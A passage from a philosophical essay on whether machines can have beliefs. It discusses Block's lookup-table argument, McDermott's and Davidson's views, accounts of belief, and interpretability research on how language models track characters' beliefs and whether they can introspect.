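The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block also described a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. The count then depends only on the interrogator's fifty sentences, so it falls to (10^15)^50, or 10^750. At the same pace, Turing's five minutes would allow about eight sentences, four of them the interrogator's. That would still require 10^60 replies, about a thousand times the number of atoms in the sun.

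McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful count. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and arrived at about 10^367 possible messages per turn. For fifty exchanges, he gives a total of about 10^17,500. (His own figures multiply out to 10^18,350, but nobody could build either table.)

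Block did not think the size of his imagined machine mattered, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. A claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it.

A test doesn't have to meet that standard. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks. Footprints in the snow are good evidence that someone has walked past, even though it is logically possible that the wind made them. Real language models are also much too small to be Block's machine. Bonard mentions that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it could not store 10^60 replies and must compute most of what it types. McDermott describes a proposal by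 David Dowe and Alan Hájek to limit the size of any program that takes the test, because a small program can do well only by compressing information about the world.

Block also suggested that a machine might match a real Aunt Bertha without a huge table, since she would get bored, misread questions and ramble. A modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might be enough. McDermott replied that nobody had a realistic plan for such a program, and that anyone who tried to write one would soon be doing serious research on language and knowledge. Language models can now hold the conversation, and they are programs of manageable size. We can be sure that they are not lookup tables, but they may still rely on a large collection of tricks.

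### A table made from a mind

McDermott also denied that we know that Block's table is mindless. He objected first to how it was made. If actors or programmers imagined every conversation in advance, the judge would really be talking to them after a delay. Block had anticipated this objection and contrasted his machine with a two-way radio, where the person who thinks up the replies has to hear the questions. The programmers never hear the judge's questions. McDermott did not think the delay made such a difference, so he looked for a way to produce the table without any writers.

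Suppose that scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and, leaving consciousness aside, has her beliefs. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, for example by replacing an instruction to repeat an operation three times with three copies of the operation. An hour's conversation can take only a finite number of courses, so in principle someone could unroll the whole Bertha program until only instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, type that" remained. Each step of the unrolling is mechanical and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and the result is Block's table. McDermott could find no plausible step at which the program would stop having a mind, so he concluded that if the original program has beliefs, the table does too.

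He could add that the table keeps a sort of record, because the position reached in the table after ten minutes depends on everything the judge has typed, including where Anne put the marble.

I don't think this rescues the table. A gradual change can make a real difference even if no single step does, just as a man can go bald though no single lost hair makes him bald. Unrolling also changes what Block thought was important, the way the program produces its replies. In the original program, a single record of where the marble is might affect thousands of possible replies, so changing the record would change them all, whereas someone could alter one reply in the table without affecting the rest. Such a shared record seems a good candidate for what a believer has and the table lacks. But McDermott is right that we cannot dismiss a program just because each of its steps is dull, since all computers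 work by dull steps and perhaps brain cells do too.

### Davidson and the missing objects

In *Turing's Test* (1990), Donald Davidson argued that a machine can think only if it means something by its words. He worried that typed words do not show whether it does, and this worry would apply even to a machine that worked out its replies.

To find out what someone means, Davidson thought, we have to see what in our shared surroundings prompts their words. Suppose a small girl says "dup" whenever a duck lands on the pond. Her father sees the duck too, and works out what the word means by connecting what she says with what they are both looking at. Davidson called this arrangement of two people and an object triangulation. A judge at a keyboard gets the word without the duck. Davidson was not asking to look inside the machine. He thought that Turing had hidden too much of the outside, including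 the machine's history of dealing with objects and with other speakers. (A robotic test like that of Harnad, who also denied that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind, would let the judge see some of those dealings.)

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, replied that a machine without the right connections to the world would lack certain concepts but might still think. He used the example of a brain that has always lived in a vat. It cannot think about Plato or water, because it has had no contact with them, but it can dream, do mathematics and understand what a leg is for. Einstein's brain in a vat would not be stupid. Kuczynski says that if Turing's machine cannot think, the reason must be something other than its missing connections.

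This is a good reply to the claim that such a machine could not think at all, but it doesn't answer Davidson's complaint about evidence. We only know that the brain in the vat thinks because Kuczynski has told us that it is just like a person's, and a judge who has only text doesn't have that information.

*Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (Akoğlan 2024), a Turkish article on Davidson's view of machine intelligence, applies the objection to language models and concludes that they challenge it without overcoming it. But these models are connected to the world through the people who wrote the text they learned from. Similarly, we can refer to Plato without having met him because our use of his name goes back, through other people's, to someone who knew him. Kuczynski notices that scientists might pass on their own connections to a machine in this way, and avoids the complication by imagining a machine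 that comes together by chance in a sandstorm. The complication still applies to language models, because they learned from people's writing. It is less clear whether a second-hand connection is enough for a word such as "thirsty".

Davidson's objection affects Sally and Owen differently. Neither the judge nor the machine has ever seen Sally, so the judge has no advantage there. But people understand her story because they have handled real marbles and watched people look for things, and a transcript cannot show whether the machine's words "marble" and "look for" are about anything.

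In Owen's case, everyone can observe the chat. The judge can ask the machine to quote the message that made Owen think the meeting was at ten, or to point out the one with a spelling mistake. If the machine picks out the right messages again and again, it fairly clearly uses "message" to refer to messages. A typed test can therefore meet Davidson's demand, but only for a small part of our vocabulary. That part includes the words we need to discuss who has read what, but not words like "sofa".

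### What it takes to believe something

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a machine to believe the meeting is at nine, and how much a conversation can show depends on who is right. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) briefly describes how three kinds of account would apply to AI.

Interpretationists such as Dennett think something has beliefs if treating it as having them helps us usefully explain and predict its behaviour. Dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel think that to believe something is to be inclined to act and react as believers typically do. Schwitzgebel counts feelings and private conclusions among these reactions, as well as outward behaviour. Representationalists require an internal state that stands for what is believed and plays the right part in guiding behaviour.

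| Account | What the machine needs in order to believe the meeting is at nine | What its messages are | Block's table, if it existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | behaviour that we can best predict by treating it as believing this | part of that behaviour | would probably count as a believer, for an hour |
| Dispositionalist | an inclination to say, conclude and do what such a believer would | some of those inclinations at work | would have the inclinations that show in typing, but perhaps no others |
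| Representationalist | an internal state that stands for this and guides what it does | effects of a state that the judge cannot see | would probably not count |

On the first two accounts, a conversation is direct evidence, because typing "we moved it to nine" is part of what having such a belief consists in. The evidence is also partial, because it leaves out other things a person with the belief does, such as setting the alarm and running for the bus. It leaves out much less for a program that only types.

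The machine's messages also have to fit together. If it tells Owen that the meeting is at nine and then recommends a bus that gets Nadia there at half past nine, it may not clearly believe either time. Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt can change what a language model does, and counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of settings, to achieve coherent goals. A single right answer is weak evidence on any of these accounts, so a tester should ask about the meeting again later, in different words and for a different purpose.

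For representationalists, even a consistent conversation is only indirect evidence, though it may be good evidence. Bonard argues that we don't have to understand a machine's workings before we test it for mental capacities, just as we don't have to understand brains to know that people communicate. He would first spell out which capacities communication requires, then find experiments that test for them, and finally run those experiments on the machine.

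His comparison with people is fair up to a point. But we each also know from our own case what lies behind such behaviour, and have good reason to think that other people's brains work in much the same way. We lack that reason when a machine passes the same experiment, and the same behaviour can have a very different cause, as Block's table illustrates.

### Language models and the characters they play

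Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, used conversation to look for a mental process in an OpenAI model from 2022. When they asked whether it talked to itself silently, it answered yes. They then gave it tasks that people would naturally do by saying words in their heads. When asked who was the first man on the moon and told to give only the last word of its answer, it typed "Armstrong". But when asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it gave "bells" instead of "sleigh". It answered correctly that "dog" rhymes with "log", but also answered that "shorten" does not rhyme with the invented word "lorten". To explain this, it contrasted the words' vowel sounds, but gave "o" for both.

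Mann and Gregory found the evidence mixed at best and thought an advanced autocomplete program could have produced all of it. Since we know the model is such a program, they say, we should be extremely reluctant to ascribe mental states to it, and it is probably a mistake to keep using Turing-style tests as a guide to machine minds.

The model's claim to have inner speech is worthless as evidence, because people have written a great deal about theirs. But calling a model "autocomplete" or "word statistics" leaves open what it has learned to do. Bonard similarly suggests that GPT-3, in learning to complete text, might have developed the intermediate goal of working out what the writer intends, though he doesn't claim that it did.

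Mann and Gregory define inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. Later reasoning models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, which nearly meets the definition if we accept that the models are agents. I doubt that many people would change their minds about machine beliefs because of this, so inner speech was perhaps not the best thing to look for.

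Others accept that a model says what a believer would say, but deny that it speaks for itself. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. One of their examples is twenty questions, in which a person settles on an object and then answers questions about it. A model can answer the questions without having settled on anything. If the user goes back and asks it to reveal the object again, it may name a different one that fits the same answers. In that case it had no particular object in mind, although its character claimed to have chosen one.

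This is a strong reason not to take a model's remarks about itself at face value, but a weaker reason to think that it has no beliefs at all. GPT-4.5 told judges about its interests while playing a shy nineteen-year-old, which doesn't show that the model enjoys video games. But an actor who plays a doctor with a mistaken diagnosis usually knows what is really wrong with the patient. A model that plays a mistaken character well for an hour also has to keep track of the facts, or the character will soon be right by accident. Its object in twenty questions may change each time, but it will probably name the same capital of Australia whether it is playing a pirate or a librarian.

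In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories of representation. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that the models have these inconclusive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident, and Rapaport counts them among those who infer from the models' performance that the models think. Rapaport holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. He may be right about how people will come to treat these machines, but a tester cannot find out whether a machine believes something by deciding how to treat it.

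### Asking a machine what it used to think

The Smarties task is about the child's own earlier belief, so a typed version might seem to test whether a machine has one. Here is a constructed example with a different box:

1. The tester types, "I have a closed egg box here. What do you think is in it?" The machine answers, "Eggs."
2. The tester types, "I've opened it, and it's full of golf balls."
3. The tester asks, "What did you think was in the box before I opened it?"

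If the machine answers "eggs", it has done something that most three-year-olds cannot do. But its earlier answer is still in its input, as the start of the Sally story was, whereas the child's spoken answer was gone as soon as she gave it. The machine can therefore answer by finding what it typed before, without ever having believed anything about the box. Another program, or someone looking over the tester's shoulder, could read the transcript and report just as accurately what the machine "thought".

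Removing the transcript does not help. An ordinary language model starts a new conversation with no record of earlier ones, because talking to someone does not change its parameters. If the program keeps notes between conversations, it will read those notes, which are just a shorter transcript.

A better version would keep the guess out of the transcript. The tester uses a hundred containers whose contents are hard to predict, such as a hatbox from an attic or a jar from a garage shelf. She describes each one to the machine without asking what is in it, then copies the conversation and asks for a guess only in the copy. In the original, she reveals the contents and asks what the machine had thought was inside. She then gives the original transcript to a different model and asks it what the first machine had thought.

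Suppose the first machine's answers match the guesses in the copy for 80 of the containers, and the other model's answers match for 55. Both had the same transcript, so the first machine seems to have drawn on something about itself. Ward describes work by Felix Binder and colleagues suggesting that language models can use internal information to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations.

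This would still not show that the machine remembers an earlier belief. A second copy of the same model that had never been in the conversation would do just as well, because it would process the transcript in the same way. Both may just be working out what they would guess about a hatbox. People sometimes reconstruct their past beliefs this way too, but a child who sees a Smarties tube presumably expects Smarties before anyone asks her. A model may have no expectation about the hatbox until someone asks, just as it may have no object in mind during twenty questions. In that case, asking the copy for a guess creates the guess. Someone would have to look inside the model to find out whether it had an expectation before the question.

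### What researchers have found inside models

As a language model processes each word, it computes many numbers, called activations. Researchers can try to read information from these activations, and they can change them to see whether the model's answers change. Making such changes is important because a model might contain information that it never uses.

Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang took both steps in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), using two models with about seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. In one of their stories, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk, with or without her seeing. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell whether a statement about the milk was true according to the barista and whether it was true in fact. Activations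 in some parts of the models contained enough information to tell both. When the researchers pushed the activations in the directions the classifiers had found, the models' scores on questions about beliefs changed dramatically, so the models were evidently using this information or something closely related to it.

The word "self" in the title suggests more than this, since it refers only to the point of view of someone who knows the whole story. The models distinguished the barista's version of events from what was true in the story, as a reader must to answer questions about her. But the story was made up, and keeping track of what is true in a story is different from believing it.

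*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, gives a more detailed account of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Put simply, the model goes through these steps:

1. It gives the characters, containers and drinks labels according to the order in which they appear.
2. When it processes the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob, the bottle and the beer together.
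3. When someone asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, it looks for the drink stored with the labels for Bob and the bottle.
4. It uses the label of that drink to go back and fetch the word "beer".

If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another label for this fact. It then uses the label to add Bob's actions to its stored information about Carla.

The researchers checked these steps by running the model on two stories and moving selected activations from one run into the other. If they had correctly identified what those activations did, the model's answer should change predictably, for instance from one drink to the other, and it mostly did.

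These results count against the idea that the model merely associates phrases like "while she was away" with an object's old location. It has a procedure for tracking who did and saw what, and nobody wrote that procedure for it. But the procedure looks a lot like the simple program that lists who was in the room each time an object moved. Steps 1 to 4 could just as easily track which shirt is in which suitcase, and only the label for who can see whom has much to do with minds. The results are good evidence that the model tracks what characters believe, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether it has beliefs of its own.

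Another experiment suggests that the machinery is not specific to minds. Yuheng Wu and colleagues, in *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (2025), identified the parameters that mattered most to models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Altering as few as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters significantly lowered this performance, but also made the model worse at locating information in a text and at understanding language in general. In some models, these parameters were closely connected with how the model encodes word positions. This fits well with the order-dependent labels that Prakash and colleagues found.

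The most relevant experiment I know of on a machine's own states is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. He put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. In other runs, he also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's processing of the text before the word. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for it.

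The transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference in the model's answers must have come from its earlier activations. The conversation about the egg box could not have shown this. Still, the ability is unreliable. In a related experiment, the best model detected an inserted concept only about 20 per cent of the time. Meaning to say a word is also much simpler than believing that there are eggs in a box.

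To find a machine's own beliefs, researchers would need to look for a state that functions more like a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) propose that such a state should be accurate, coherent with others like it, uniform across topics and used by the model.

Researchers could use the meeting at Nadia's flat as a test. They would find the state that seems to stand for the new time and change it from nine to ten. If the model then gave Owen a different answer about the gym, suggested a later alarm and recommended a later bus, one state would be guiding all three responses, as a belief does. If only one sentence changed, the state would be more like an entry in Block's table. The researchers could then ask the unedited model to play someone who wrongly thinks the meeting is at ten. If the character's lines changed while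 the state for nine stayed the same, that would be evidence that the model has its own version of the plan, separate from the part it is playing.

### Whether ascribing beliefs requires having them

Ward defines theory of mind as having mental states about other mental states, such as beliefs about what others believe. By this definition, a machine that ascribes to Ruth the belief that her umbrella is in the hall must itself believe that she thinks so. This doesn't prove that the machine has beliefs. If ascribing a belief to Ruth means believing something about her, the machine's right answers don't show that it ascribes one unless we already have reason to think that a belief produced those answers.

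If ascribing a belief to Ruth only means treating her as having it, a program may be able to do this without believing anything. A messaging application, for example, treats you as knowing what a message says when it stops sending you reminders about it. Llama's labels for Bob and Carla are much more flexible, but on their own they may be only a better version of the same thing.

To keep Owen's party secret, a machine has to combine a record of what he knows with facts about the party, Nadia's wish to surprise him and what he might conclude from an evasive answer. It can treat his belief as false only by comparing it with some version of the facts, and that version has to guide what it types in situations nobody has planned for. Interpretationists and dispositionalists would say that a machine that does this reliably already has much of what it takes to believe something. Representationalists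 would still want to find the state responsible for its behavior.

On any of these accounts, the evidence that a machine has beliefs comes from its consistent use of its own version of the facts. A machine can show this by ascribing beliefs to other people, though that is perhaps a demanding way to do it. A program that plans a complicated train journey and sensibly revises the plan after a cancellation may be almost as good a candidate for having beliefs, even if it never mentions anyone's mind.
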